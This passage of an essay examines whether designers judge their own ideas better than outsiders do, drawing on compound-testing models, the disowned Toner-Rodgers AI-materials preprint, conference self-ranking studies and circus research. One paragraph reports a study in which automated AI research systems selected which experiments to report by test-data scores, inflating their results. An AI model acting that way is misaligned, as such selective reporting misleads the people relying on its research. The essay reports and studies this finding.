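Design knowledge is useful for selection only if it changes what the laboratory tests. The search model of Agrawal and colleagues, in which an innovator tests the most promising candidates first, can put a value on it. As before, a success pays 1 and a test costs *c*. If the candidate at rank *z* has an estimated chance *q<sub>z</sub>*, the chance of still having no success after *z* tests is

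*S(z) = (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)(1 − q<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − q<sub>z</sub>)*

The chance of finding a success within *z* tests is therefore 1 − *S(z)*. The expected number of tests is 1 + *S*(1) + … + *S*(*z* − 1), because the innovator runs each further test only if all the earlier ones failed. The expected profit is the chance of success minus *c* times the expected number of tests.

Suppose the chemist has four compounds whose true chances of working are 40%, 20%, 10% and 4%, and each test costs 0.05. She tests up to three, starting with the most promising and stopping when one works. She leaves out the fourth because its expected payoff, 0.04, is less than the cost of the test. Her chance of success is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 57%. She expects to run 2.08 tests and make a profit of 0.464.

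A colleague who can't tell the compounds apart would give each the average chance of 18.5%, consider all four worth testing, and test them in random order. Her chance of success is slightly higher, at 59%, because she would also test the fourth compound, but she runs about three tests on average and her expected profit falls to 0.435. The difference is small with four compounds, since she can afford to test them all. With a billion possible molecules, she would probably run out of money long before she reached a good one.

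In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) use a simpler version in which an AI system proposes compounds one at a time and each has the same chance of success. If that chance is 2%, the team needs 50 tests on average to find a compound that works. If it rises to 5%, the team needs 20. They add that scientists are unlikely to take the proposals at face value and may also use their own judgment to decide what to test first. An outside judge would help here if she could recognize the better proposals, but otherwise she would add work without saving any tests.

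### The discovery curve

In the 2023 model, Agrawal and colleagues call the estimated chances, listed by rank, a hazard function. The discovery curve shows the share of candidates at each rank that actually prove good. A single batch has only one candidate at each rank, which is either good or bad, so a researcher has to average over many batches or over a range of ranks to estimate this share.

The hazard function and the discovery curve match only if the designer's estimates are right. If she is sure that her first ten compounds will work and that the rest won't, her hazard function is steep. But if those ten succeed no more often than the rest, her discovery curve is flat. The laboratory can't draw the full discovery curve if it stops at the first success, as the innovator in the model does.

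### A richer batch with a worse judge

An invented example shows how the quality of a batch and the skill of its judge combine. A group of chemists designs 100 compounds, of which 10 are good, and each chemist flags those of her own compounds that she thinks are worth testing. A program designs another 100, of which 20 are good, and an outside judge decides which of those to flag. The laboratory tests every flagged compound instead of stopping at the first success.

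| | Human batch, judged by its designers | Machine batch, judged by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Good compounds | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Good compounds flagged | 8 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Bad compounds flagged | 18 (20%) | 40 (50%) |
| Tests | 26 | 52 |
| Hit rate | 8 of 26 (31%) | 12 of 52 (23%) |

The machine batch yields four more discoveries, but at a lower hit rate and with twice as many tests. Twice as many of the program's compounds work, yet someone who looked only at hit rates would conclude that they were worse. Random testing of the designers' batch would give a hit rate of 10%, and the designers' judgment raises it to 31%. The outside judge raises the machine batch's rate only from 20% to 23%. If she could judge as well as the designers, she would flag 16 good compounds and 16 bad ones, and half of her tests would succeed.

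The better batch to invest in depends on the cost of a test. If a test costs a tenth of what a success is worth, the net value, in units of one success, is 12 − 5.2 = 6.8 for the machine batch and 8 − 2.6 = 5.4 for the human batch. If a test costs a fifth, the human batch does better, with 2.8 against 1.6. These figures leave out the cost of designing the compounds, which is probably lower for the program.

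The discovery curves also show how many good compounds the judges rejected. The designers rejected 74 compounds, of which 2 (about 3%) are good. The outside judge rejected 48, of which 8 (17%) are good, not far below the 23% among those she flagged. If a test costs a tenth of what a success is worth, the laboratory should test her rejects too, since more than a tenth of them are good. An outside judge who knows how little she can tell would recommend those tests, while an overconfident one would advise against them, and the laboratory would miss eight good compounds.

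To find out whether the machine made the outsider's job harder, the laboratory could also give her the chemists' batch. If she again flagged 60% of the good compounds and 50% of the bad ones, she would get 6 successes from 51 tests, or 12%. Her difficulty would then come from not having designed the compounds or from lacking the designers' skill, not from the machine.

### Attachment to one's own work

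The example assumes that designers use what they know honestly. But someone who has spent three weeks on a compound has reasons to want it to work. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues quote Polanyi's remark that a scientist's vague sense of a problem "must turn into a personal obsession" before it leads anywhere. He thought this commitment improved scientists' guesses, because they risk their time, money, prestige and self-confidence on them. The same risks could make a scientist slow to admit that a guess was bad.

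If the chemist is equally fond of all her compounds, their order stays the same, but her fondness can still change when she stops testing. If she doubles every estimate, a compound with a 3% chance of success seems to have a 6% chance, so she pays for a test that costs 5% of what a success is worth. If she ranks her compounds together with a colleague's, hers also move up the list and displace better ones.

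Attachment could cancel the whole advantage. Suppose the designers in the example become so generous that they flag 90% of their good compounds and 60% of their bad ones. They then get 9 successes from 63 tests, or 14%, which is little better than choosing at random. They still know why the other 54 compounds might fail, but they no longer act on that knowledge. Only experiments that compare people's judgments of their own and others' ideas can show whether knowledge or attachment usually has the larger effect.

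### Whether a machine designer has anything to report

A program presumably has no prestige to lose, and its maker could set it to save every step. Liu and colleagues point out that when researchers work with AI agents, the instructions, abandoned directions and intermediate results already exist as text. If a program tries forty variants and keeps one, a judge can look up the other thirty-nine. That would give an outside judge more of the design history than she usually gets from a human colleague.

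But a program that writes a hypothesis in one go may have no rejected variants to record. Ma warns that an AI system can produce the prose of an argument without an underlying network of claims and evidence. If someone asks such a system for its assumptions and weakest step, it may compose a plausible answer on the spot. The answer could still help, as a critic's comments would, but it wouldn't be a report of anything the system learned while designing.

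The system could also have design knowledge that it can't express. Polanyi objected to the idea that computers could reproduce thought because he believed that mental processes don't consist entirely of steps someone could spell out. *AI in Science* replies that this was a problem for older AI systems, which relied on explicit rules, but may not be for systems that learn from examples, which could store something like tacit knowledge in their internal numbers. It concedes that both people and such systems may be unable to explain fully how they reach their judgments.

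In one special case, the team could get what a program has learned about a molecule as a single number. *AI in Science* considers a search in which exactly one molecule works and the team has no reason to prefer any of them before consulting the program. If the program has learned the right probabilities, the chance that it proposes a given molecule equals the chance that the molecule works, so the team could rank the proposals by this number. A language model's hypotheses are harder to rank this way, because the probability the model assigns to a sentence also depends on how common the wording is.

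There is some evidence that a machine's records help an outside judge. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out research and write it up. Both chose which experiments to report partly by how well they scored on the test data, which makes results look better than they are. They then had a language model look for such flaws. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right 74% of the time. These were flaws in completed research, so the result doesn't establish that logs would help anyone predict which untested hypotheses are true.

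## The materials-laboratory study that MIT disowned

If designing a compound teaches a scientist something about its quality, she should find a machine's compounds harder to rank than her own. Toner-Rodgers reported this effect at a large materials laboratory in a preprint, but MIT says it has no confidence in the data or the research. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists named in the preprint's acknowledgments, say that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussions. The figures below come from the preprint and are not evidence about scientists or AI. They are still worth examining because the preprint is the best-known version of the claim, and because readers can check whether its conclusion would follow if the figures were real.

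### What the preprint reported

Toner-Rodgers described an experiment involving 1,018 scientists in 221 teams at a large US company he didn't name. Starting in May 2022, the company supposedly gave the teams a new AI tool in three waves about six months apart, choosing each team's wave at random. Scientists entered the properties they wanted, and the tool proposed compounds that it predicted would have them. Teams still waiting for the tool served as the comparison group. He reported that the tool led scientists to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents.

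He also claimed to have over 1.6 million entries from the scientists' activity logs, which a language model sorted by type of work. After the tool arrived, the share of research hours spent generating compounds fell from 39% to under 16%, while the share spent evaluating them rose from 23% to 40%. Testing rose from 37% to 44%, and total hours stayed the same. In this account, the scientists did much less designing and spent much of their time judging compounds the tool had designed.

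To measure how well the scientists judged compounds, he plotted discovery curves. With the tool, the curve was higher overall because more of the compounds were good, but flatter because those tested first had less of an advantage over those tested last.

He divided the scientists into quarters by how well they had judged compounds before they had the tool. The top quarter became only a little worse at ranking, while the bottom quarter ranked the tool's compounds essentially no better than chance. Even the top quarter did no better than chance during the first five months, but it then improved steadily, while the bottom quarter never improved.

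Toner-Rodgers also reported that 447 of the 1,018 scientists answered a survey in May and June 2024, and that 88% of respondents said AI-generated compounds were harder to evaluate than those from previous methods. His explanation was that "designing a material provides information about its quality."

That explanation was his own. The questionnaire asked how hard the compounds were to evaluate, how often scientists could spot a bad one without making it, and how useful they found their training, experience and intuition. It did not ask why evaluation was harder. Scientists could add comments in a text box, but he cited none that supported his explanation.

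He used the other answers to explain why some scientists judged better than others. In the top quarter, 62% said they could often rule out bad compounds without testing them, compared with 34% in the bottom quarter. The better judges also put more weight on their scientific training and their experience with similar materials, and the top quarter were 3.4 times as likely to have published an article on the material they worked on. He concluded that knowledge of the field made them better judges, which is plausible but separate from the claim about designers.

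### How the study came apart

The preprint impressed prominent readers before MIT disowned it. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post from the day of MIT's statement, quotes Acemoglu calling it "fantastic" and Autor saying he was "floored". According to the same post, Robert Palgrave, a critic of earlier claims about AI and materials discovery, was skeptical when the preprint came out, mostly because a material's novelty is hard to define. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both referred to the preprint, according to Stanford's *Aidan Toner-Rodgers*, an entry in a list of misconduct cases.

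*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, describes what happened next. The author had presented the work at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar in November 2024 and posted it in December on arXiv, a public preprint repository. On January 5, 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about its integrity. He thought the tool was too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. The only US materials companies he knew of with so many scientists were 3M and Corning, and he couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret.

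On January 31, Corning filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com. The organization found that the preprint's author had apparently registered it. He never responded, and Corning won control of the address. In February, Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's committee on discipline, which reviewed it in private. The author kept promoting the work and presented it at a Materials Research Society workshop in March.

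MIT published its statement on May 16. It had told the author to ask arXiv to withdraw the preprint, and when he didn't, it made the request itself. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. arXiv has since removed the preprint, citing "concerns about the validity of the data" and incomplete ethics review board requirements, according to an editor's note to The Atlantic's podcast episode about the study, *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

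It is still not publicly settled whether any of the data were real. MIT says privacy law and its own policies prevent it from disclosing the review's outcome. Dugan and Lahart write that the author appears to have invented the entire study, and Corning and 3M both told them that neither company had run the experiment or shared data with him. He didn't return their calls, but he had told other students that the data were genuine and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company wanted to pull out. The earlier drafts make his account harder to believe. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in an April 2024 draft to 221 in a September one, and the share of idea generation attributed to AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

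Some warning signs were in the preprint itself. In The BS Detector, a writer with a background in materials science doubted that any company had over a thousand people working on materials discovery, spread so evenly across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. He also found it suspicious that nearly every measure gave a clear and convenient result, because a real trial on such a complicated subject would normally leave some questions open.

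The survey also has problems. The questionnaire promised scientists that their answers were anonymous, yet Toner-Rodgers said that he matched the answers to individual performance records. He also reported that scientists recalled spending 36% of their time on generating, 26% on judging and 42% on testing before they had the tool. That adds up to 104%, even though the questionnaire had a fourth category for other work. Elsewhere in the paper, one estimate of the tool's effect on discoveries is marked as significant at the 1% level but is only 1.9 times its standard error, which would normally miss even the 5% level. Honest papers contain arithmetic slips too, so these two errors don't prove that anyone made up the data, but a broken promise of anonymity is more serious.

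In January 2026, the abstract of Toner-Rodgers's study, including its headline figures, was still on EconPapers, an index of economics research. Some who covered the study have added corrections. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for example, wrote about it on his blog in February and later added a postscript about MIT's concerns. Articles that took their figures from the preprint have the same problem as the preprint, so they don't independently support the claim, however many there are.

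### Would sound data have supported the claim?

If the experiment had taken place exactly as described, the random rollout would be good evidence that the tool flattened the discovery curve, but it wouldn't show why. The tool would have changed who designed the compounds, but it could also have changed the kinds of compounds, how much they differed in quality and how many there were to judge. Any of these changes could have flattened the curve.

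The tool's compounds were less familiar. Toner-Rodgers reported that 73% of the surveyed scientists thought the tool produced more novel designs than other methods, and that the new materials differed more in structure from known ones. A scientist who has spent ten years on one family of alloys would probably struggle to rank compounds from another family, even if a human colleague had designed them.

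The reported learning fits this explanation well. The best judges improved after five months of practice, although they still hadn't designed the compounds they were judging. The explanation based on design could still be right, because practice could also have taught them how the tool tends to go wrong, making up for some of the knowledge they missed by not designing the compounds. The tool was also changing, since its training included the results of the scientists' tests, and the later compounds may have been easier to tell apart. But in that case it is odd that the weakest judges didn't improve at all.

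The same curve could appear if the candidates varied less in quality, even if the judge didn't change. Suppose a chemist can tell promising compounds from doubtful ones but can't see finer differences. Her colleagues design 100 compounds. 40 look promising, and 30% of those work. The other 60 look doubtful, and 5% of those work. Tests are cheap, so she runs all 100, starting with the promising ones. Her discovery curve starts at 30% and drops to 5%, and 15 compounds work in total.

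Now suppose a program designs 100 compounds, having already removed every one the chemist would have doubted. All 100 look promising to her and 30 of them work, so she has to test them in random order, and her curve is flat at 30%. The number of good compounds has doubled and the curve has flattened, as in the preprint, but she is exactly as good a judge as before. She designed none of the compounds in either batch, so design knowledge can't explain the difference.

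Larger batches could also make judging harder. The preprint's scientists tested more compounds after the tool arrived, and they presumably had more to choose from. Their evaluation hours rose by about three-quarters. If the number of compounds to evaluate rose by more than that, each one got less attention, and people usually judge less accurately when rushed.

The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. A scientist who found the tool's compounds "somewhat harder" to evaluate might have meant that they were strange, that they all looked equally good or that there were too many. She was also reporting how difficult the work felt, which may differ from how accurately she did it. According to the questionnaire's introduction, the answers would influence the laboratory's future decisions about AI, so a scientist worried about her job would have had a reason to stress how much skill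 it took to judge the tool's suggestions.

Toner-Rodgers checked some alternative explanations. He reported that judging skill was almost unrelated to whether scientists found the tool confusing, whether they trusted it, or which materials they worked on. But these checks concern why some scientists judged the tool's compounds better than others did, not why the compounds were harder to judge.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that many scientists were already judging compounds they hadn't designed before the tool arrived. In the preprint, teams divided the work, so different people often designed and evaluated a compound. In these cases, the tool only replaced one outside designer with another. If the curves flattened in these cases too, the cause must be something about machine-made compounds, because the judges hadn't designed the earlier ones either.

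The preprint even used this division of labor to measure each scientist's skills. Leaving out the random error, its equation amounts to

*chance that a compound is good = average design skill of its designers + average judging skill of its judges + adjustments for the type of compound*

Because the equation adds the two skills, it has no term for whether a judge had also worked on the design. It treats a scientist as equally skilled at judging her own compound and a colleague's. Yet the preprint later explains its main result by claiming that designers judge their own compounds better. The quarters of "good" and "bad" judges therefore rest on an equation that leaves out this effect.

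Toner-Rodgers could have tested that effect directly with the records he described. He could have taken only the compounds from before the tool arrived and compared those whose judges had helped design them with those whose judges had not. People would have designed all of them, and he could have matched the two groups by type of material. He said that a queue assigned scientists to compounds mostly according to who was free, so strong judges shouldn't have been concentrated in either group. A steeper discovery curve for the judges who had helped with the design would have supported the claim, but he reported no such comparison.

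## Experiments and field data on people judging their own and others' ideas

Other researchers have made comparisons close to the one Toner-Rodgers left out, using conference papers, circus acts and ideas from laboratory experiments. People produced nearly all of these, so nothing peculiar to machine-made ideas can explain the results.

The largest studies took place at machine-learning conferences. Researchers there often submit several papers at once, so organizers can ask an author which of her papers is best and compare her answer with the reviewers' scores.

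### Authors ranking their own papers

For *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), Su, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 6,538 papers in 2023. They sent the survey right after the submission deadline, before reviewers had scored anything, and told authors that their answers wouldn't affect any decisions. In the survey, 1,342 authors with more than one paper ranked their own papers by quality, covering 2,592 papers in total.

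On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave an average score of 4.80 to the papers that authors ranked first and 4.50 to the papers that authors ranked last. ICML accepted 38% of the first group and 26% of the second. The difference in scores is small, but with so many authors it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

For 42% of the authors, the paper they ranked last scored at least as high as the one they ranked first. The survey had asked them how likely this was, and their average answer was 37%. Reviewers' scores are noisy, so even an author who ranked her papers perfectly would sometimes see a worse paper outscore a better one.

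### Correcting reviewers' scores

Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania, who worked on the ICML study, had already proposed a use for such rankings. His isotonic mechanism, described in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them agree with the author's ranking. Suppose four papers, A to D, score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks them A, C, B, D. Because the author ranks C above B despite its lower score, the method gives both papers their average, 5.5, and leaves the scores of A and D unchanged.

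Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so Su and colleagues tested the method against other reviewers' scores. For each paper, they picked one score at random, corrected it using the authors' rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's remaining scores. The correction reduced the average squared error by 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. Two other ways of combining co-authors' rankings reduced the error by 19% and 23%.

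Some of this improvement may not depend on what authors know. Suppose two papers both deserve a 5, and each receives a score that is two points too high or too low, at random. The average squared error is 4. If the author ranks the papers by tossing a coin and the scores are 7 and 3, there is an even chance that the ranking contradicts the scores, in which case the method changes both to 5 and removes the error. Over all the possible scores, the average squared error falls from 4 to 3, a 25% reduction from a ranking that contains no information. A random ranking would increase the error if one paper were much better than the other, so the size of this effect depends on how similar each author's papers are.

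Another check in the study gives better evidence that the order matters. ICML chose 81 of the ranked papers for talks, and 32 of these were also among the 81 papers with the highest corrected scores. When the team reversed the rankings of a random 20% of authors, the number fell to 26, so the real rankings contained some information. But the reviewers' uncorrected scores picked out 31, only one fewer than the corrected scores.

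### Why an overconfident author can still rank well

Authors are bad at predicting whether a conference will accept their papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors at NeurIPS in 2021, when the conference received 9,034 papers. They told the authors that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of papers in recent years, and asked for the probability that it would accept each of theirs. The median answer was 70%, but NeurIPS accepted only 25.8%. Predictions up to 35% were fairly accurate on average. Above that, papers with higher predictions were no more likely to be accepted.

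The team scored each prediction by its squared difference from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who read none of the papers and answered 25% for each, the usual acceptance rate, would average about 0.19. The most senior group, authors whom NeurIPS had invited to oversee reviewers, did much worse, averaging 0.33.

Overconfidence doesn't change how an author ranks her papers if she is equally overconfident about all of them. If the true chances of her three papers are 40%, 25% and 10%, and she adds 40 points to each, she will say 80%, 65% and 50%. She also can't rank every paper first, however good she thinks they all are. But a ranking doesn't remove favoritism. If she adds 40 points only to the weakest paper, perhaps because it took her three years, it moves from last place to first.

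The NeurIPS data fit this explanation. Rastogi and colleagues looked at pairs of papers by the same author where NeurIPS accepted one and rejected the other. The author had ranked the accepted paper higher in 66% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ranking the papers by the author's predicted probabilities gave very similar results. So although these probabilities were far too high, they were moderately useful for comparing one author's papers.

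### Whether authors' rankings predict citations

Reviewers' opinions are a questionable measure of whether authors know more than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) therefore counted citations to the ICML papers over the 16 months from July 2023. They had usable data on 1,527 papers by 797 authors. For each author with several accepted papers, they compared the one she ranked first with the one she ranked last, and did the same for rejected papers. They then repeated the comparison using review scores instead of the author's ranking. The table gives the average number of citations.

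| Papers sorted by | Accepted, top | Accepted, bottom | Rejected, top | Rejected, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Review score before authors replied | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Review score after authors replied | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Papers that authors ranked first received about twice as many citations on average as those they ranked last, and only the authors' rankings produced statistically significant differences. But a few very popular papers raise the averages a lot, and the typical first-ranked paper did only slightly better than the typical last-ranked one. The median was 8 citations for first-ranked papers and 6 for last-ranked papers among those accepted, and 3 and 2 among those rejected.

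One accepted paper received 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a lower final score than the authors' other papers. Without it, the citation gap between top and bottom accepted papers falls from 13.5 to about 10 when papers are ranked by their authors, and rises from 8 to about 11 when they are ranked by final review score, assuming the paper counts once in each average. Authors' apparent lead over reviewers on accepted papers therefore depends on this one paper. Recognizing such a paper is valuable, but one success doesn't show that authors can do it reliably.

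The authors' lead over reviewers is more convincing for rejected papers, where review scores barely separated the more cited from the less cited. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may score less carefully once a paper falls below the standard for acceptance. If so, the authors were compared with reviewers who weren't trying very hard.

The team also looked at the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. Of these, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first, while 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's papers. Five had at least one author who ranked them last. Ranking such a paper last isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgment, since someone who submitted just two papers, both excellent, has to put one of them last.

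Authors can also make their own predictions come true by spending more time improving their favorite paper, talking about it and writing follow-up work that draws attention to it. The results held when the team excluded self-citations, and favorites had appeared online only four days earlier on average. The team also argues that publicity at the conference can't explain citations in the following two months, because new papers take longer than that to write. But more than half of the papers were online before their authors saw the reviews, so authors had plenty of time to promote them before the conference.

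### What else authors know

Even if authors predict better than reviewers, their advantage may not come from having designed the work. An author compares her papers side by side, whereas each paper usually gets different reviewers. If paper A gets generous reviewers and paper B gets harsh ones, A can score higher even if B is better. A well-read colleague who compared both papers might do as well as the author.

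Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, simulated 6,538 papers and a set of reviewers to show how much side-by-side comparison could help. Each reviewer had a personal bias of up to two points too high or too low. Averaging the reviewers' scores gave a typical error of 0.850 points. Correcting the scores with the reviewers' rankings of the papers they had read reduced the error to 0.752. Authors' rankings reduced it only to 0.787, even though the simulated authors ranked their papers perfectly. Using both reduced it to 0.709. When the reviewers had no such bias, using their rankings made the estimates slightly worse. The results depend on how closely real reviewers resemble the simulated ones, but they show that outsiders' rankings could provide much of the benefit of authors' rankings.

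Authors also know how their experiments turned out, including those they left out of the paper, whereas the chemist ranking her untested compounds has no such results. Some of what ICML authors knew may therefore have come from testing their ideas rather than thinking of them.

Co-authors share much of this knowledge, yet they often disagree. In the NeurIPS survey, two co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers put them in opposite orders 32% of the time. At ICML, co-authors disagreed on 31% of pairs with similar review scores and 26% of pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. If one paper in each pair is better, and each co-author errs independently and equally often, a 32% disagreement rate means each is right 80% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Co-authors talk to each other and probably make some of the same mistakes, so they may be right less often than that.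 Rastogi and colleagues raise the possibility that no objective ranking of papers exists. Co-authors may also have worked on different parts of a paper and learned different things about it.

Outside judges can also tell a designer things she didn't know. Rastogi and colleagues asked NeurIPS authors about their papers again after the first reviews. In about half of the 4,435 responses, authors said their opinion of their paper's contribution had changed. In more than 30% of the responses about papers NeurIPS later rejected, they said it had improved. Only 12% of those eligible responded, and authors with bad reviews may have been less willing to answer.

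### When the rankings have consequences

Authors had no reason to lie in either survey, since nobody would use their answers to make decisions. That has now changed at ICML, where Su and Su announced in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference would compare reviewers' scores with scores corrected by authors' rankings. If the two differ a lot, the people overseeing the reviews can reread them or find another reviewer. They see only the size of the difference, so they don't know whether the author thinks the reviewers were too harsh or too generous. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, propose also using the rankings to help choose award winners.

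Weijie Su proved that honest ranking is an author's best strategy under his method, provided that an extra point is worth at least as much to her on a high-scoring paper as on a low-scoring one. An author who cares only about how many of her papers are accepted doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a conference accepted every paper with a corrected score of at least 6, and her two papers scored 8 and 5. If she ranked them honestly, only the first would be accepted. If she claimed that the weaker paper was better, the method would change both scores to 6.5, and both would be accepted. ICML avoids this problem by not using corrected scores as a cutoff.

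Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rejoinder* that authors could still favor their students' papers or those on which they are first author. Wang and Shi add that major conferences take place every year, so authors can try different rankings and learn what works. In the 2023 survey, 59% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Su, Zhang and colleagues are running a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 on how the number of papers an author ranks affects the benefit. In May, they expected to report results later in the year.

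### Circus performers and their managers

Designing things may also make someone a better judge of work in general, including other people's. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals, including people who create acts and managers who choose among them, to predict how well new acts would do with audiences. According to Roberto (2016), in *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't*, Berg then compared the predictions with the acts' popularity among more than 13,000 audience members.

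Circus creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than circus managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own acts, according to the Baker Retailing Center's *Funded Phd Research*. The trade magazine CU Management reports that creators overestimated how well their own acts would do. Managers were no better at predicting success than a panel of laypeople, according to Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016).

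This is nearly the opposite of the claim that designers should have their largest advantage with their own candidates. Designing acts seems to have given the creators a general skill that they could apply to their colleagues' work. A follow-up laboratory experiment suggested that they did better than managers because creators both come up with ideas and evaluate them, while managers only evaluate. Berg concluded that organizations trying to innovate may do better not to separate the two roles completely (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2016).

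However, circus acts are a poor test of design knowledge. The audience judged the acts from videos, so the other professionals could also see everything that might affect its reaction. A creator knows which tricks she dropped, but this may tell her little about whether strangers will enjoy the ones she kept. The chemist's doubt about a hydrogen bond is different, because her colleague can't see it in the drawing and the bond may determine whether the compound works. Berg's results are better evidence about attachment, which can bias a performer's judgment as well as a chemist's.

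Creators lost some or all of their advantage over managers in judging ideas if they had previously had success with poor ones. They may have learned the wrong lesson about what audiences like. Scientists could face the same problem if they learn from acceptance or citations, because weak work is sometimes accepted and cited.

### Choosing from the same six ideas

The studies so far compare people who judged different candidates or judged them in different ways. An experiment in *Creativity*, an article about selecting one's own and other people's ideas, avoids this problem. Each participant came up with six ideas for solving a social problem and chose the most creative one, and another person chose from the same six. The two choices were equally creative on average, so having produced the ideas gave people no advantage in choosing among them.

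The experiment's design is excellent, but its result is less informative than it looks. Neither group chose ideas that were more creative than the average of the six, so they did no better than picking at random. A task in which nobody can tell good candidates from bad ones can't measure whether a designer's extra knowledge helps. A person also learns much less from thinking of six ideas in one session than from three weeks of work on a compound.

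People who choose less creative ideas may be judging them by a standard other than creativity. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of research on group creativity, reports that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, and an idea has to be original to count as creative. Someone who picks the most practical of her six ideas may have judged its practicality well. The way people choose also matters. In two experiments in the University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020), people who relied on intuition chose ideas that were more creative than average, while people who deliberated did not. Comparing designers with outsiders under conditions where people can choose well would be a much stronger test.

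### Grant reviewers and unfamiliar proposals

An outside judge's accuracy may also depend on how close an idea is to her own work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied this in a grant competition at a leading research university (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, so that reviewers who knew a topic well didn't systematically receive better or worse proposals than those who didn't.

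Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise. They may notice problems in their own field that others miss, or they may hold familiar work to a higher standard. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show which projects would have succeeded.

Under either explanation, a proposal reviewed by specialists will probably score lower than an equally good one reviewed by people from neighboring fields, which is a problem when choosing among proposals. Having the same reviewers score both would help, although one proposal can still be closer to their expertise than the other.

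The lower scores for novel proposals matter for the claim about designers because an idea is often more novel to people who didn't produce it. A chemist usually knows her own compound's unusual features well, while her colleague is seeing them for the first time. The colleague could undervalue the compound because it is unfamiliar, even if the chemist's design notes give her all the information she needs to judge it.

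Greater expertise doesn't necessarily help people judge new ideas. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* quotes Berg's view that as people learn more about their field, their ability to predict the success of new ideas is "likely to decrease, or at best remain the same." He was talking about creative work, and his remark may not apply to judging whether a scientific hypothesis is valid, since knowing that somebody has already tried a reaction and failed is surely useful there.

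### What acceptance and citations fail to measure

Reviewers rarely repeat a paper's experiments, so their decisions don't test whether the paper is right. Separate NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same paper, which means an author who disagrees with a decision may just have been unlucky with her committee.

Citations measure significance better than validity. A correct result in a small field may receive three citations, while a flawed paper in a crowded field receives hundreds, some of them from critics. Sixteen months is a short time for measuring even significance. The ICML team also found that authors' favorites received more stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but stars measure popularity too.

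The conference data could also miss much of what designers know, because authors ranked only the papers they had finished and submitted. A researcher may have started ten projects, recognized that seven were hopeless, and submitted the other three. Even if she ranks those three no better than a reviewer could, she may have shown excellent judgment in dropping the seven. No reviewer saw the abandoned projects, so nobody can compare her judgment of them with an outsider's.

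### Whether attachment cancels the advantage

The evidence suggests that authors are slightly better than reviewers at comparing the authors' own research papers, most clearly for papers that the reviewers rejected. This advantage may not come from having designed the work, because authors also compared their papers side by side and knew results that the reviewers didn't. The one experiment in which designers and outsiders judged the same ideas found no difference between the two groups, but neither group could choose well.

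Attachment is much easier to demonstrate. NeurIPS authors' estimates of their papers' chances of success were nearly three times too high, and circus creators overestimated their own acts. But the NeurIPS authors could still rank their papers somewhat usefully, so attachment distorted their rankings less than their estimates for individual papers.

A laboratory can use this difference by asking the chemist to rank her ten compounds, but deciding how many to test from the record of her earlier rankings. If her first choices have worked 30% of the time and her fifth choices 4%, those figures are a better guide than her confidence to whether a compound is worth paying to test.

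## Experiments that carried out human and machine research ideas

Nearly all the judges in those studies were assessing work by people. Bao and colleagues had scientists rate machine hypotheses, but nobody tested the hypotheses. In two linked studies, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford collected ratings of human and machine research proposals, then paid other researchers to carry some of them out.

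### Rating the proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers for the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* All worked in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language models. Of these, 49 wrote one research idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. All the ideas were about prompting, which means finding better ways to word or sequence the instructions given to a language model. Researchers can try such ideas within a few months and without much computing hardware.

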